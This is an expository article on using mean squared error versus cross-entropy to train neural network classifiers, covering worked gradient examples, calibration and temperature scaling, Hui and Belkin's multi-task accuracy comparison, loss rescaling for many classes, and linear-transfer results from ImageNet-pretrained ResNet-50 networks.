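# Mean squared error and cross-entropy as training losses for classifiers: accuracy, transfer and calibration

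## The two losses and how a classifier is judged

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, film reviews by whether they are favourable, or snippets of speech by the sound. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. Training requires a loss function, a formula that turns the network's output on a labelled example into one number, larger when the output is worse. An algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes how that number changes with each weight in the network, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

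Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification, but mean squared error (MSE), the standard loss for networks that predict quantities such as prices or temperatures, can also be used. Switching between them takes a few lines of code, but it changes which outputs minimize the loss. That may affect the network's accuracy, how useful its internal features are for other tasks, and how far its confidence should be trusted.

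### From an input to a decision

Take a network for K classes. An image enters as an array of pixel values and passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. The layer just before the output yields the penultimate features, a vector x that serves as the network's summary of the image. A final linear layer turns this summary into logits, one raw score per class. In the notation of Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*,

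z = Wx + b

where W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b is a vector of offsets. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network common in this literature, has 2,048 penultimate features. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, it therefore reduces each photograph to 2,048 numbers and those to 1,000 scores.

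The decision depends only on which logit is largest. The loss, and any statement of confidence, depends on the actual values.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy needs probabilities, and logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The results are positive and sum to one. If c is the correct class, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of its probability:

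cross-entropy = −log p_c = −z_c + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The right-hand form has two opposing terms. Raising the correct logit lowers the first term, while raising any logit increases the second. The derivative with respect to logit k is p_k − t_k, where t is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax, so it does not change the cross-entropy loss. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, because p_c approaches 1 only as the gap between the correct logit and every other logit goes to infinity. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that cross-entropy reaches its minimum on the training examples only as the norm of the weights goes to infinity.

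### Three losses that papers call mean squared error

"Trained with MSE" can mean at least three procedures. They have little in common beyond squaring the error, and results for one do not necessarily hold for the others.

**Squared error on raw outputs.** Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, remove the softmax and compare the logits directly with the one-hot label:

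squared error = (1/K) · [(z_1 − t_1)² + … + (z_K − t_K)²]

Mean squared error is zero when the correct class's logit is 1 and every other logit is 0. It also penalizes a correct logit above 1 or any other logit below 0, even though these favor the correct class more strongly. For tasks with many classes, Hui and Belkin also give the correct class extra weight k and raise its target from 1 to M.

**Squared error against simplex codes.** *Multiclass Learning with Simplex Coding* (Mroueh, Poggio and colleagues, 2012) gives each of K classes its own target vector, or code. The codes are vectors of length 1 in K − 1 dimensions that sum to zero, and any two have an inner product of −1/(K − 1). This arrangement separates them as widely as possible. For two classes the codes are the usual labels +1 and −1. For three they are the corners of an equilateral triangle, for instance (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87)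 and (−0.5, −0.87). The loss is the squared distance between the network's output vector f and the code v of the correct class, and the prediction is the class whose code is nearest to f. One-hot vectors are also equally far apart, and centring them on zero and rescaling them gives the same figure as the simplex codes.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, use these codes and turn outputs into probabilities with the rule

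probability of class k = [(K − 1) · (f · v_k) + 1] / K

With the triangle above, an output of (0.7, 0.1) gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The three values always sum to one because the codes sum to zero, but individual values can be negative or greater than one. For example, an output of (1.2, 0) gives 1.13, −0.07 and −0.07.

**The Brier loss.** This version keeps the softmax and squares the difference between probabilities and label:

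Brier loss = (p_1 − t_1)² + … + (p_K − t_K)²

The name comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on scoring weather forecasts. Because the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the loss per example is at most 2. Like cross-entropy, it is unchanged when the same constant is added to every logit, and no finite logits minimize it. Its gradient passes through the softmax to the logits, which changes how training behaves.

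The literature is careless with these names. Hui and Belkin write that the square loss is "also known as the Brier score", yet the loss they train with has no softmax in it. Mukhoti and colleagues use "Brier loss" for the softmax version only. The safest course with any paper is to check what it squares:

| Loss | What the formula compares | Output with zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on raw outputs | logits and one-hot label | correct logit 1, all others 0 |
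| Squared error against simplex codes | output vector and code vector | the code of the correct class |
| Brier loss | softmax probabilities and one-hot label | none at finite logits |
| Cross-entropy | softmax probability of the correct class and 1 | none at finite logits |

### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a network produces the logits (2, 1, 0) and class 1 is correct. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is −log 0.67, or 0.41. Subtracting the one-hot label from the probabilities gives the gradient (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

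Squared error on raw outputs compares (2, 1, 0) with (1, 0, 0). The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.67. The gradient on each logit is 2/3 of the difference, which comes to (0.67, 0.67, 0). A step against this gradient lowers the second logit, as cross-entropy does, but it lowers the first one as well. On the same input, with the same correct prediction, the two losses move the correct logit in opposite directions. (The Brier loss here is 0.18.)

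Other logits for the same image bring out the pattern:

| Logits (class 1 correct) | Cross-entropy | Gradient of cross-entropy | Squared error | Gradient of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | 2.24 | (−0.89, 0.79, 0.11) | 1.67 | (−0.67, 1.33, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.67, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | (−0.42, 0.21, 0.21) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.0001 | (−0.0001, 0.00005, 0.00005) | 27 | (6, 0, 0) |

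When the prediction is wrong, as in the top row, both losses lead to the same kind of correction. At (1, 0, 0), squared error and its gradient are zero, while cross-entropy can still be reduced. At (10, 0, 0), cross-entropy is close to zero, but squared error is very large.

### What the best possible output would be

Despite these differences, both losses lead to the true class probabilities under ideal conditions. The two-class case shows this with one derivative each.

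Consider all the inputs that look exactly like some given x, and let η be the fraction of them that belong to class 1. For squared error, label the classes +1 and −1 and let the network output a single number f. The average loss over these inputs is

η(f − 1)² + (1 − η)(f + 1)²

Its derivative with respect to f is 2η(f − 1) + 2(1 − η)(f + 1), which simplifies to 2f − 2(2η − 1). Setting this to zero gives the best output, f = 2η − 1, so the probability is η = (f + 1)/2. With labels 1 and 0 in place of +1 and −1, the best output is η itself.

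For cross-entropy, let z be the difference between the two logits, so that the softmax probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average loss is

−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to z is p − η. It is zero when p = η, that is, when z = log(η/(1 − η)). The softmax then returns the true probability.

Hu and colleagues compare these two optima because their scales are so different. As η goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the squared-error optimum moves from 0.8 to 0.98 to 0.998. The cross-entropy optimum moves from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9, and at η = 1 it is infinite. The Brier loss also has its minimum at p = η. The same argument holds with more than two classes. The best output under squared error is the average of the targets, which for one-hot labels is the list of class probabilities.

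### Why this settles little about a trained network

The derivation assumes that the output at each input can take whatever value is best and that the loss is averaged over the whole population of inputs and labels, but neither is true in real training.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) study the first gap in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A loss is proper if the true probability minimises its expected value, as it does for both squared error and cross-entropy. They show that minimising a proper loss within a limited family of models can still give wrong probabilities, even with unlimited data. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, about the simplest classifier trained with cross-entropy. Half the inputs belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the classes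 overlap, from −1 to 1, the true probability of class 1 is exactly 0.5. But logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, and the best one rises from about 0.19 to about 0.81 across the overlap. As a result, only half of the inputs given a probability near 0.8 belong to class 1. The same family contains a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere and is calibrated, but its loss is higher, so training moves away from it.

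Deep networks have the opposite problem, because they are very flexible but have too little data. A training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label, so the observed share of class 1 for that photograph is 0 or 1, even if people shown many similar photographs would split 70 to 30. A network large enough to fit every training label can lower either loss by moving its outputs towards these extremes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how a network trained with cross-entropy can keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident after it classifies nearly all training examples correctly. Under squared error, the training outputs settle at the finite values 1 and 0, which express complete certainty if read as probabilities. How the network then behaves on a new photograph depends on its architecture, the regularisation, the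 length of training and the data, none of which appear in the formula for the population optimum.

Błasiok and colleagues give a criterion for calibration in two-class problems. A model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting them, such as "replace every 0.9 with 0.8", would lower the expected proper loss. This expectation is over fresh data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training set. The two losses are nearly equal when the training set is massive, but they can differ greatly when it is small and the network has memorised it, so the difference has to be measured.

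### Accuracy and transfer

Test accuracy is the share of examples held out from training for which the largest output belongs to the correct class. ImageNet papers often also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the correct class is among the five largest outputs. Neither measure accounts for how far the largest output is above the others.

People often train a network on a big dataset to reuse it on another task, and accuracy on the original task doesn't necessarily predict performance on the new one. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, use networks in the two standard ways, as fixed feature extractors and as starting points for further training.

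In linear transfer, the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter discards the final layer, runs every image of the new dataset through the rest of the network, and stores the penultimate features. A new linear classifier then learns the new classes from those features alone. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues use multinomial logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They choose the strength of the penalty from 45 values using a held-out part of the training data, then refit on all the training data and report accuracy on the test set. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy whatever loss trained the original network, so any difference in accuracy comes from the features.

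Nearest-neighbour transfer trains no new classifier. For each test image, it finds the k training images with the closest features and takes a vote among their labels. Since nothing reweights the features, the method depends on raw distances. It may therefore miss a distinction that a linear classifier could pick out from a few directions in which the features vary little.

Fine-tuning continues to train all the weights on the new task, with a new final layer. In the same protocol, it runs for 20,000 steps of SGD, with settings chosen separately for each combination of loss and dataset. If the penultimate features have dropped some detail that the new task needs, a linear classifier cannot recover it. Fine-tuning can retrain the later layers to recover that detail if the earlier layers still carry it. A network can therefore do badly on linear transfer and well after fine-tuning, so which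 score is relevant depends on how the network will be used.

### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its prediction. The classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is separate from accuracy. On a task with ten equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy is 10%, no better than random guessing.

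The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sort the test predictions into them by confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins. The lower bin, from 0 to 0.5, has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.45, and 20 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.50. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, or 11%. The model is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and clearly overconfident in the upper one. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an overconfident model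 and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

Papers typically use 15 bins, and the number of bins affects the result somewhat. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that most of a trained network's predictions fall into the highest bins, which then dominate the total. They also note that ECE ignores the probabilities of all classes except the predicted one. They therefore also report one variant with equal numbers of predictions per bin and another that averages over classes.

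ECE is computed from probabilities, which a network trained with squared error on raw outputs does not produce, so researchers have to choose a read-out, the rule that turns outputs into probabilities. Hu and colleagues read the outputs directly, with the simplex formula above. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023), in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, train with squared error on the logits, then apply a softmax to them to compute ECE. For example, the output (1, 0, 0) is perfect under squared error when the first class is correct. It means a confidence of 1 when read directly, but e/(e + 2), or 0.58, after a softmax. If a network gave outputs of this shape on every test image and was right 95% of the time, it would be overconfident under the direct reading, with an ECE of 5%, and underconfident under the softmax, with an ECE of 37%.

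### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration occurs because the logits, though in a sensible order, are too far apart or too close together. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the confidence is 0.67 at T = 1, falls to 0.51 at T = 2, and rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

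The method needs labelled examples that the network has not trained on. Guo and colleagues, who made it popular for neural networks, pick the T that minimises cross-entropy on those examples. Mukhoti and colleagues instead try values up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the lowest ECE. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958, and they prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits is guaranteed to preserve every prediction. They also discuss why minimising cross-entropy again can help when training has already minimised it. The classical explanation is that a network with a huge number of weights can overfit its training data, whereas a single number fitted on fresh data hardly can, but they add that theoretical work on overparametrised models suggests a more complicated picture.

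Temperature scaling is a useful control when comparing losses. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration between models, and rescaling removes these differences. If a gap in ECE between a cross-entropy network and a squared-error network disappears once each has its own best T, the gap was due to scale, which a single number fitted in seconds can correct. The control requires a softmax read-out, or at least positive probabilities, so it has no direct counterpart for raw outputs used directly, which can be negative.

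## Accuracy on the training task: the 28 comparisons of Hui and Belkin

Early comparisons of the two losses covered one or two tasks each, and their results were mixed. Kline and Berardi (2005), in *Revisiting squared-error and cross-entropy functions for training neural network classifiers*, note that previous research had found no appreciable difference. They generated artificial data from three groups with known distributions and trained networks to estimate the probability that a case belongs to each group. Cross-entropy had a clear practical advantage. But the networks had at most five units per layer, and the aim was to estimate probabilities accurately, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of large classifiers.

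Golik, Doetsch and Ney (2013), in *Cross-Entropy vs. Squared Error Training*, compared the two losses on real tasks. They trained one network on 50 hours of English speech, with 4,500 classes of speech sound, and another on handwriting, with 79 classes of character. They used a softmax with both losses, so their squared error is the Brier loss. The word error rate (roughly the share of words the system gets wrong) was 30.9% with cross-entropy and 47.4% with squared error on speech, and 22.7% and 24.4% on handwriting. A search over learning rates, starting weights and stopping conditions did not close the gap on speech.

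The trouble came early in training. With a softmax, the gradient of squared error can be tiny on examples the network gets badly wrong, so training stalls. When Golik and colleagues started from a network already trained with cross-entropy, a few more epochs (passes through the training data) with squared error lowered the error rates to 30.5% and 21.9%. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives a similar slowdown for a much simpler model, in which the speed of learning under squared error has an extra factor of K/(K − 1) · p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. If all K classes start out equally likely, this factor is initially 1/K.

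### Squared error with 100 classes

In *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification*, Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak (2020) removed the softmax and varied the number of classes. They used data from CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. They trained the same large image network for 200 epochs each time and tuned the initial learning rate by hand for each loss.

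With 25 randomly chosen classes, both losses reached perfect training accuracy, but cross-entropy did better on the test images. With all 100 classes, test accuracy with squared error stayed below 20%, even after an aggressive search for a better learning rate. Demirkaya and colleagues then weighted the error on the correct class by √(K − 1), where K is the number of classes, which is about 10 for 100 classes. Training accuracy rose above 90% and test accuracy rose to around 65%, much closer to the cross-entropy result.

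They explain the failure by the number of constraints each loss imposes. To minimise squared error, the network must hit K target values for every training example. For cross-entropy to be low, the correct logit only has to be well above the others, whatever their values. This difference can be severe for a linear classifier. If the centres of 100 classes all lie in a 20-dimensional space, no linear map can send them to 100 independent one-hot vectors, and at least 80% of the squared error of an all-zero output must remain. Cross-entropy can still approach zero if the classes are well separated.

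That bound cannot be the whole explanation for deep networks, because they can learn features with more dimensions than there are classes, as ResNet-50 does on ImageNet. Demirkaya and colleagues also note that their network had 36.5 million weights and only 5 million equations to satisfy. A solution probably existed, but SGD did not find it.

### Hui and Belkin's experiments

Hui and Belkin ran a far broader comparison on language, speech and images. They suspected that cross-entropy owed its dominance more to habit than to evidence. Their tables cover 14 datasets:

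- The language tasks include deciding whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a film review is favourable (SST-2), and which character comes next in a text (text8 and enwik8). The networks include BERT, a pretrained transformer, and older recurrent networks.
- The speech tasks use TIMIT, the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ) and 100 hours of Librispeech audiobooks. Only the loss of the acoustic model changes. The language model and the decoder that turn its output into words stay the same.
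- The image tasks use MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

For each task, Hui and Belkin used an architecture and settings from the literature that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. They trained with each loss from five random starting points and averaged the results. For squared error, they removed the softmax, which they found impeded optimisation, and adjusted the learning rate on some tasks. They also rescaled the squared-error loss on most tasks with many classes.

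Hui and Belkin stopped cross-entropy training when validation accuracy had not improved for five consecutive epochs. They reported squared-error results both under this rule and after training for exactly as many epochs as cross-entropy had used. The second method equalises the amount of computation and, as they note, favours cross-entropy.

### The results

Hui and Belkin report that squared error did as well as cross-entropy or better in 22 of 28 tasks (17 of 20 in an earlier version of the paper). But their results tables contain 27 accuracy or error rates, excluding supplementary measures such as top-5 accuracy. Squared error is better in 17, tied in 5 and worse in 5. Under the equal-epochs rule, it is better or tied in 20.

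| Task and network | Classes | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Squared error, equal epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT (accuracy) | 2 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| MRPC, recurrent and convolutional (accuracy) | 2 | 73.2 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| text8, Transformer-XL (accuracy) | 27 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| enwik8, Transformer-XL (accuracy) | 204 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Librispeech, recurrent (word error) | 1,000 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
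| Librispeech, transformer (word error) | 1,000 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet (accuracy) | 10 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (accuracy) | 1,000 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet (accuracy) | 1,000 | 74.6 | 77.0 | 74.6 |

All figures are percentages. A lower word error is better.

On ImageNet, the two losses are practically level with ResNet-50, but cross-entropy leads by 2.4 points with EfficientNet, a more compact image network. This is its largest lead in the study. The squared-error EfficientNet seems to have trailed because it learned less from the training photographs, on which it reached only 75.1% accuracy, against 81.4% under cross-entropy. It generalised well from what it did learn. Hui and Belkin trained it with EfficientNet's default settings and for the same number of steps as the cross-entropy network, so different settings might have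 closed some of the gap, although nobody knows how much.

In speech recognition, Hui and Belkin noticed that the advantage of squared error grew with the size of the dataset, and they left open whether this was a coincidence. Their results with a transformer acoustic model suggest that it may have been. Word error on WSJ was 5.7% for squared error and 5.8% for cross-entropy, and squared error was slightly worse on the larger Librispeech.

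### Random starts and training time

Two runs with the same settings but different random starting weights end with slightly different accuracies. Hui and Belkin report that squared error had the smaller spread in 21 of 28 tasks. In the 27 main rows of their table, it had the smaller spread in 19. For Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.18 points with squared error and 0.48 with cross-entropy. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, typically off by about a third, so any single row is weak evidence, but the tendency is fairly consistent across all the rows.

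On the two-class language tasks, accuracy rose about equally fast under both losses. With 1,000 classes, squared error could take longer. ResNet-50 needed 168,885 training steps on ImageNet with squared error, 50% more than the 112,590 for cross-entropy. The recurrent Librispeech model trained for 30 epochs with squared error and 20 with cross-entropy. Squared error's lead in word error was 0.8 points after those 30 epochs, but 0.3 points when it also stopped at 20. The equal-epochs column is more relevant to a reader concerned with training time, and the other column to one who wants the best final model.

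### Why many classes call for rescaling

For tasks with many classes, Hui and Belkin changed the loss to

rescaled squared error = (1/K) · [k · (z_c − M)² + the sum of z_j² over all other classes j]

where c is the correct class. With k = 1 and M = 1 this is the ordinary squared error. They used k = 1 and M = 15 for TIMIT's 42 phone classes and for WSJ's 52 classes, and k = 15 and M = 30 for the 1,000 classes of Librispeech and ImageNet.

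The gradient at the start of training shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and every logit is zero. The derivative of the rescaled loss with respect to the correct logit is

(2k/K) · (z_c − M) = −2kM/K

For plain squared error the derivative is −2/1,000, or −0.002. Rescaling with k = 15 and M = 30 makes it −2 × 15 × 30/1,000, or −0.9. Under cross-entropy the softmax gives each class a probability of 0.001, so the derivative is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. Plain squared error therefore pushes the correct logit up about 500 times more weakly than cross-entropy, while rescaled squared error pushes it up almost as strongly.

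| Classes | Plain squared error | Rescaled as in the experiments | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | not rescaled | −0.5 |
| 10 | −0.2 | not rescaled | −0.9 |
| 42 (TIMIT phones) | −0.048 | −0.71 | −0.976 |
| 204 (enwik8) | −0.0098 | not rescaled | −0.995 |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | −0.002 | −0.9 | −0.999 |

With two classes, plain squared error starts with the stronger push. This fits the similar training curves on the two-class language tasks.

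The size of the gradient cannot be the only problem. A higher learning rate would make up for a gradient that is uniformly too small, and Demirkaya and colleagues searched hard for a good rate. They also define squared error without the factor 1/K, so their gradient on the correct logit starts at −1 however many classes there are, yet training still stalled at 100 classes. The balance between the correct class and the others probably matters as well. Each example has one logit that should rise and K − 1 that should stay at zero, and a larger k gives the correct logit more weight in the loss.

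M works differently. In a linear classifier that starts from zero, raising the target from 1 to 30 makes every output 30 times larger at every training step, so the predicted classes do not change. Any benefit from M must therefore come from the earlier layers of a deep network, which receive larger gradients and have to change more to reach the larger target. Hui and Belkin offer M as an empirical finding, having observed that it further improved performance when the number of classes was very large.

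Rescaling has a side effect on confidence. If an input belongs to a class with true probability η, the output for that class that minimises the expected rescaled loss is

z = kηM / (kη + 1 − η)

With k = 15 and M = 30, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to an output of 28.1, and a probability of 0.1 to an output of 18.75. A higher probability still gives a higher output, so the best prediction does not change. But dividing the outputs by 30 gives 0.94 and 0.63, which are far from the true probabilities. Anyone who wants probabilities from such a network has to invert the formula or choose another read-out.

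### How much the count can support

A tally of wins is a poor summary here because it counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 3 points and wrongly treats all tasks as independent evidence. In 12 of the 27 rows, the two losses are within 0.1 points. One of these is the ResNet-50 result on ImageNet, where mean squared error leads, but cross-entropy leads when both losses get the same number of steps.

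Only eight rows show a gap of at least half a point. Squared error leads in six of them, but those six come from only three datasets. Three are different networks on MRPC, two are the word and character error rates of a single Librispeech model, and one is the character error rate on TIMIT. Hui and Belkin say that they count the two error rates of one acoustic model as separate tasks. Squared error trails in the other two rows, which are enwik8 and ImageNet with EfficientNet.

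The MRPC results need particular caution. The dataset has about 3,700 training pairs and 1,700 test pairs, so squared error's 1.7-point lead with BERT amounts to about 29 test pairs. Averaging over five random starts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which pairs ended up in the test set. Hui and Belkin also used a learning rate for squared error on MRPC that was 2 to 2.5 times the rate for cross-entropy. The two recurrent networks reached 94.6% and 98.3% training accuracy under squared error but only 84.9% and 92.5% under cross-entropy. A higher rate might have helped cross-entropy too.

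On most other tasks, the bias probably favours cross-entropy instead. Researchers had chosen the architectures, regularisation and training schedules because they worked well with cross-entropy, and Hui and Belkin changed little beyond the learning rate. They conjecture that squared error would do better still with networks designed for it, and that rescaling might then be unnecessary. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

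The enwik8 result is especially hard to interpret. Hui and Belkin state that they rescale the squared error for tasks with 42 or more classes. Enwik8 has 204, yet their list of settings gives k = 1 and M = 1, which means no rescaling. The learning rate listed for squared error is also a tenth of the rate for cross-entropy, although the two rates are equal on text8, which uses the same network. Cross-entropy scored 0.8 points higher on enwik8, but the comparison used squared error without the rescaling that their rule requires.

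Even after these objections, squared error on raw outputs gives about the same accuracy as cross-entropy on a wide range of tasks, provided that the experimenter removes the softmax, sets a suitable learning rate and rescales the loss when there are many classes. This contradicts the common belief that cross-entropy is clearly superior. In the later squentropy paper, Hui and colleagues likewise describe the finding as "similar or better" accuracy on most tasks. The stronger claim, that switching to squared error usually improves accuracy, depends on small margins and a few datasets.

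### Transformers and larger networks

Eleven of the 27 rows involve transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Squared error does better in seven, ties in two and does worse in two. But six of the eleven use BERT, which was pretrained with cross-entropy, and squared error was used only for the last three to five epochs. The two character-prediction tasks most resemble training a language model, but they have 27 and 204 classes, while a large language model predicts one of tens of thousands of word fragments. With 50,000 classes, the initial gradient of plain squared error on the correct logit would be −0.00004, and nobody has established which values of k and M would suit that case.

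No one appears to have replicated Hui and Belkin's comparison on transformers or at a larger scale in 2025 or 2026. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) reports that transformers trained from scratch with the Brier loss converged more slowly and performed worse than those trained with the logarithmic loss, which is cross-entropy. The training settings came from earlier work with the logarithmic loss. Because this experiment kept the softmax, it is more relevant to Golik and colleagues' results than to Hui and Belkin's.

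The nearest recent work is *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025), which examines what happens as networks become wider (more units per layer), with the standard way of setting initial weights and one learning rate for all layers. In a wide network, a large learning rate can make the logits explode after a few steps. Under squared error, the gradient on each logit is proportional to the logit minus its target, so it explodes too, and training fails. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is a probability minus 0 or 1, which is never larger than 1 in size, so the logits can grow very large while the rest of the network remains stable.

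Haas and colleagues prove that for deep fully connected networks of width n trained with SGD, the largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n under squared error, but only 1/√n under cross-entropy. If a network becomes 64 times wider, the limit falls by a factor of 64 under squared error and 8 under cross-entropy. At the low rates that squared error requires, the hidden layers of a very wide network hardly change during training, so the network learns almost no new features.

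This disadvantage depends on the standard set-up. An alternative called maximal update parametrisation (μP) sets the initial weights and learning rates separately for each type of layer, so that every layer keeps learning at any width. Haas and colleagues predicted that the gap between the losses would shrink under μP, and it did for eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They suggest that squared error may be worth reconsidering in such set-ups. The evidence is limited because they compared training accuracy on fully connected networks. They also trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but with cross-entropy. Their theory still gives a specific reason to think that the standard set-up favours cross-entropy, and it predicts that this bias will grow with network width unless the experimenter changes how the learning rates scale.

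## Transfer to new tasks: nine losses compared on ImageNet

Two networks can reach the same accuracy on ImageNet with very different features. Kornblith and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, then tested how useful their features were on other image datasets. Squared error and cross-entropy gave nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 77.2% and 77.0%. But new linear classifiers trained on the fixed features averaged only about 48% accuracy across eight other datasets with squared error, compared with 76% with cross-entropy.

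### The nine losses and their tuning

Ordinary softmax cross-entropy is the baseline, and six of the other losses are variants of it. Label smoothing spreads a little of the target probability evenly over all classes. Dropout randomly sets some of the penultimate features to zero at each training step. Two variants add a penalty, one on large weights in the final layer and one on large logits. Logit normalization fixes the length of the logit vector, and cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the features and that class's weights. The eighth loss, sigmoid cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The ninth is Hui and Belkin's rescaled squared error.

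Kornblith and colleagues trained 72 networks, eight per loss from different random starts, all with the same optimiser, batch size, weight decay and image augmentation. They chose the settings specific to each loss by finding which gave the highest accuracy on 50,046 images held out from the ImageNet training set. For most losses they did three training runs per candidate setting. Squared error had so many candidates that they did only one run for each, and they narrowed the range by hand until all the networks reached similar accuracy.

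The search ended at k = 9 and M = 60, with the whole loss multiplied by 10. These values did better than the ones Hui and Belkin had suggested. With 1,000 classes, the initial derivative with respect to the correct logit is −2 × 9 × 60/1,000 = −1.08, or −10.8 after multiplying by 10. The small initial gradient that hampers plain squared error on many classes was therefore not a problem here. Squared error still took 196 epochs to reach its best accuracy, compared with 146 for cross-entropy.

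Kornblith and colleagues do not count squared error's 0.2-point lead over cross-entropy on ImageNet as a significant improvement, and cross-entropy leads on top-5 accuracy, 93.4% to 92.8%. The other seven losses all beat cross-entropy by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

Despite the similar accuracies, the squared-error networks fitted the training images less closely (91.7% training accuracy, against 93.6%) and made different mistakes on the validation images from networks trained with any other loss. Even when the eight networks for each loss were combined by vote, the squared-error and cross-entropy predictions differed on 11.5% of the images.

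### Fixed features on eight datasets

The eight target datasets cover dishes, birds, scenes, cars, pets, flowers and two sets of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Some share classes with ImageNet, which affects how the results should be interpreted. To measure this overlap, Kornblith and colleagues took a network trained with cross-entropy, kept its original 1,000-class output, and matched each ImageNet class to a class in the new dataset, choosing the matches that classified the most images correctly. They did not train the network on the new dataset. The table lists the resulting accuracy as "overlap".

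| Dataset | Classes | Overlap | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 71.2 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 65.1 | 92.4 | 82.2 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 34.6 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 20.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 39.9 | 22.1 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 15.4 | 74.6 | 39.8 | 34.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 7.6 | 94.0 | about 46 | about 48 |
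| Birdsnap (bird species) | 500 | 7.0 | 55.4 | 21.8 | 33.6 |
| Stanford Cars (make, model and year) | 196 | 4.0 | 60.3 | 15.3 | 45.0 |

All figures except the number of classes are percentages or percentage points, and the two accuracy columns are for linear transfer.

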